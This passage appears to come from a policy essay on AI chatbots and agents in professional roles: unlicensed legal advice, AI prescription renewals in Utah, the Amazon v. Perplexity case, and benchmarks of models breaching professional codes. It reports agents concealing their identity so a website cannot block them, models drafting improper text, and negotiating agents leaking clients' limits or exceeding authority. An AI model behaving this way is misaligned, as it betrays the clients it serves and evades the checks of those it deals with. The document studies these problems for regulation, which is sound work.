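Banning the use of one model for both sides of a dispute would be drastic. If people chose at random among four equally popular models, the two sides would pick the same one in a quarter of disputes. The developer would also have to ask every user who the opponent was. Law firms ask this, but a chatbot company that did so would end up with a register of millions of people's disputes.

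A rule written for software could instead require separate memory for each client and forbid training on clients' conversations without consent. It could also require companies to disclose large contracts with a client's opponent and to warn users that the other side may consult the same model. The warning is easy to give and would help the tenant most, since a tenant who expects the other side to predict their choices can decide on the minimum they will accept before asking the chatbot.

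### Advice without a lawyer

The Model Rules are written for work that involves a lawyer, but many people now take their legal problems straight to a chatbot. State laws on the unauthorised practice of law forbid nonlawyers from giving legal advice. Anyone may explain the law in general terms, but generally only a lawyer may apply it to a particular person's situation.

Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, tested whether chatbots would give help that only lawyers may give. They collected 65 American court decisions about nonlawyers who had practised law, in areas such as immigration and foreclosure. For each case, they wrote a first-person account of the client's problem and three requests for the kind of help the court had reserved for lawyers. They gave these to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026.

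Of the 26,910 responses, 58.4% contained legal advice that a nonlawyer may not give. The share ranged from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1, and newer models tended to give such advice more often. The exact percentages are uncertain because another language model labelled the responses, and its labels matched the researchers' labels less closely than the researchers' labels matched each other.

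Company policy may explain part of the trend. In its 2023 constitution, Anthropic told its models to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice, and it dropped that instruction in the 2026 version. Claude Fable 5, released after the change, gave such advice 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5. But the comparison is between a top paid model and a free one, so the new policy may not account for the whole difference.

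Four lawyers also read ten conversations each. They complained more about chatbots failing to ask for essential facts than about invented cases. In immigration cases, some of the advice would have made migrants more visible to the officials trying to deport them. A lawyer who missed such a risk might be incompetent too, but the client could complain to the bar and sue for malpractice. Someone who relied on a nonlawyer generally can't sue for malpractice, because there was no lawyer-client relationship.

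The strict rule could also leave many people with no legal advice, because they can't afford a lawyer and a chatbot may be their only alternative. Escher and colleagues doubt that chatbots improve access to justice, but their study doesn't compare people who used one with people who had no help.

An American court may soon decide whether a chatbot can practise law. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with the insurer Nippon Life in 2024 and later wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her she couldn't. According to the complaint, quoted in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, she then filed 21 motions with ChatGPT's help. Nippon Life sued OpenAI for $300,000 in damages and another $10 million in punitive damages. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that the case was still pending in October 2026.

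OpenAI's defence is that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool". If so, Dela Torre did the legal work herself, which is lawful because people may represent themselves. On this view, a lawyer who uses ChatGPT still owes the client every duty in the code, but nobody owes a professional duty to someone who uses it for their own case. An Illinois law of 1917 that bans corporations from providing legal services seems to fit the dispute better, but Kalish notes that Nippon Life sued under an older law written for unlicensed individuals.

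Legislatures can change the law whatever the court decides. In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for writing wills and other documents, was practising law. The Texas legislature then exempted software that carries a disclaimer. A disclaimer protects the seller but does little for a user who has no one else to ask. New York legislators are considering a narrower rule that would forbid chatbots to pose as licensed professionals and let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. That rule would not make a chatbot's legal advice any better.

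### Who may prescribe medicine

In the United States, only a practitioner with a state licence may prescribe medicine. The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill in the House of Representatives, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner if the state authorises it and the Food and Drug Administration has approved, cleared or authorised it. By April 2026 the bill had no cosponsors and had not moved since it was referred to a committee in January 2025, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 238*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

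The bill resembles the state laws that made driving software the "driver", and it has the same weakness. It would make a program's prescription valid without specifying who examines the patient or who answers when the patient calls at night about side effects.

Utah's approach is closer to an exemption. In a pilot announced in January 2026, an AI agent made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure. It can renew only what a licensed provider has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), physicians check the agent's output for the first 250 patients, and the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections.

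In May, the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time. At those rates, the AI would recommend about 65 renewals per 1,000 requests that a physician would not have approved. How serious this is depends on the physician's reasons, since a physician may want a recent blood test or may think the drug is dangerous for that patient.

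The agreement rate is weak evidence of safety because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They may also have been inclined to accept the AI's recommendation if they saw it first. Utah's AI office has started an independent review, in which outside physicians should decide the same cases without seeing the AI's answer. Even 250 renewals without a dangerous mistake would be compatible with a dangerous-mistake rate of up to about 1.2%, so the state would need to keep checking a sample of renewals after the first phase.

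Utah's AI office has also considered whether the agent should need access to the patient's health record from an ordinary doctor. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the agent's situation with how doctors across the country routinely decide on renewals. Regulators faced the same choice with warning triangles, where a substitute could match either the ideal or what people actually do. An agent could easily do better than usual practice by checking the record at every renewal, so the state has less reason to accept what a busy doctor does.

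The clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah say the pilot took them by surprise, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions* (2026). Leaving them out matters because the contract suspends the conduct rules they enforce. A licensing board also knows which prescribing complaints are common, such as renewals that continue for years without an examination, and could have suggested conditions to prevent these problems.

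### An agent in a customer's account

Ordinary software agents that need no licence also raise the question of whose act it is. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon inside the customer's password-protected account. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it would not authorise this. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity then declined to use a "user-agent string", a label that browsers send to websites, which would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

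In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity from accessing customers' Amazon accounts. It found that the customers' permission was probably not enough without Amazon's, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. It reasoned that the user accesses Amazon with the help of Perplexity's tool, so Perplexity itself probably doesn't access it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the decision in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

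For now, the customer's permission probably covers the agent under the anti-hacking law. But the appeals court did not create a general right for agents to stay anonymous. According to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*, the court limited its ruling to the facts of the case and set no broader principle for AI agents.

A customer's permission for an agent to act doesn't settle whether the agent should identify itself. A friend who collects a parcel for a customer has permission, but the clerk can still see that it is someone else. Identification would help a store tell a customer's agent from a thief with a stolen password, or investigate an unusual order. But a store that recognises agents can also block the ones that compare its prices with a competitor's. Lawmakers could require agents to identify themselves and forbid stores from blocking them without a security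 reason. This would be a small separate rule, like the proposed requirement for special lights on driverless vehicles.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning resembles OpenAI's defence, since both treat the user as the one who acts. This view suits shopping better than litigation, because a customer can check the basket and cancel a wrong order, but a claimant without a lawyer can hardly judge whether a motion is any good.

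### Tests against professional duties

*TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 2,635 requests that would violate the professional codes of American lawyers, American doctors or financial analysts. Strong general models met basic expectations, while models specialised in law, finance or medicine often failed. Refusing was always the right answer, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

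*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov et al., 2026) pairs every improper request with a proper one in the same setting. It uses fifteen Russian professional codes, including those for lawyers, notaries, doctors and auditors. Fourteen model versions each answered 279 improper requests, such as a notary's request to draft a clause that the notaries' code forbids. Another model compared each answer with the relevant rule in the code, and its verdicts closely matched those of human specialists.

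The answer conflicted with the code in 67% of cases. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, complied with the code on 84.9% of the improper requests and refused only 7 of the 279 proper ones. The worst model complied with the code on 11.8% of the improper requests. Warnings were a poor sign of caution, because 73% of the answers that gave a warning but did not refuse still included the improper text. The table shows how often the answers complied with the code for some types of duty.

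| Duty | All fourteen | Best three | Other eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 61% | 90% | 53% |
| Not misleading people | 37% | 79% | 25% |
| Professional competence | 30% | 77% | 17% |
| Conflicts of interest | 25% | 65% | 14% |
| Following required procedures | 23% | 67% | 11% |

Anichkov and colleagues point out that confidentiality overlaps with privacy, which general safety training already covers. Duties specific to the profession, such as disclosing a financial interest, get less attention. The eleven weaker models also complied with prohibitions twice as often as with obligations. A request to leave something out of a client's statement looks like ordinary editing, so a model can detect the problem only if it has learned the code.

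In these tests, a professional asked for the improper text. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates*, instead examined agents that negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a client on their own. Liu turned duties from the law of agency into checks that a program can run on the record of each negotiation. An agent must not accept a deal worse than the client's limit, must ask before exceeding its authority and must keep the client's secrets.

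Across 17 open-weight models, 48% of agreements violated at least one of these duties. Depending on the model, agents revealed the client's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. A simple scripted agent that kept the limit secret won 70% of the available gain on average, and adding one sentence that revealed the limit reduced this to zero. Liu's scripted opponent always exploited this disclosure, but real opponents may not. None of the leading closed models were tested, and most models ran with reasoning switched off, so the results are weak evidence about the best agents available today.

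### Hidden breaches and duties to a client

Liu could check every duty because the clients were simulated and their limits were recorded. Real breaches of a professional code are much harder to see than a car in a closed lane. A tenant who loses a case after bad advice may think the case was weak, and neither the opponent nor the judge has much reason to correct the tenant.

Reading an AI agent's output would reveal only some of its breaches of a professional code. An auditor's report, for example, may look perfect even though nobody counted the stock. Anichkov and colleagues examined 745 clauses from professional codes and found that only about one in five could be violated through text alone. Many of the others stated no duty, and some concerned what the professional does afterwards.

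The records are also private. California's DMV can demand a robotaxi's camera footage after a violation, but a regulator that demanded a client's conversations would expose the secrets the rule protects. The regulator could instead send test clients with invented problems, much as Escher and colleagues did. Companies could also run checks like Liu's on their own records and report only the totals, and an auditor could confirm that the checks work. Both methods would miss some breaches but would detect a fault that affects thousands of clients.

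Clients can waive many professional duties after a proper explanation, because those duties protect them. For example, a client may let a lawyer share a secret, or may agree to certain conflicts of interest. A passenger can't give a car permission to run a red light, because traffic rules mostly protect strangers. To get a valid waiver, an agent needs a way to explain the choice to the client and ask, and a box that the user ticked when signing up should not count as consent.

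Duties to a client also require partiality. A self-driving car should take as much care of a pedestrian as of its passenger, but a tenant's adviser should try to get the deposit back even if the landlord needs the money more. The adviser must still obey the law, as law-following AI would, and must not deceive the court. The client also needs someone to be answerable if the job is done badly. When no lawyer is involved, that can only be the company that offers the agent, so lawmakers could make the company owe users competence, confidentiality and loyalty, and require it to carry insurance against its failures.
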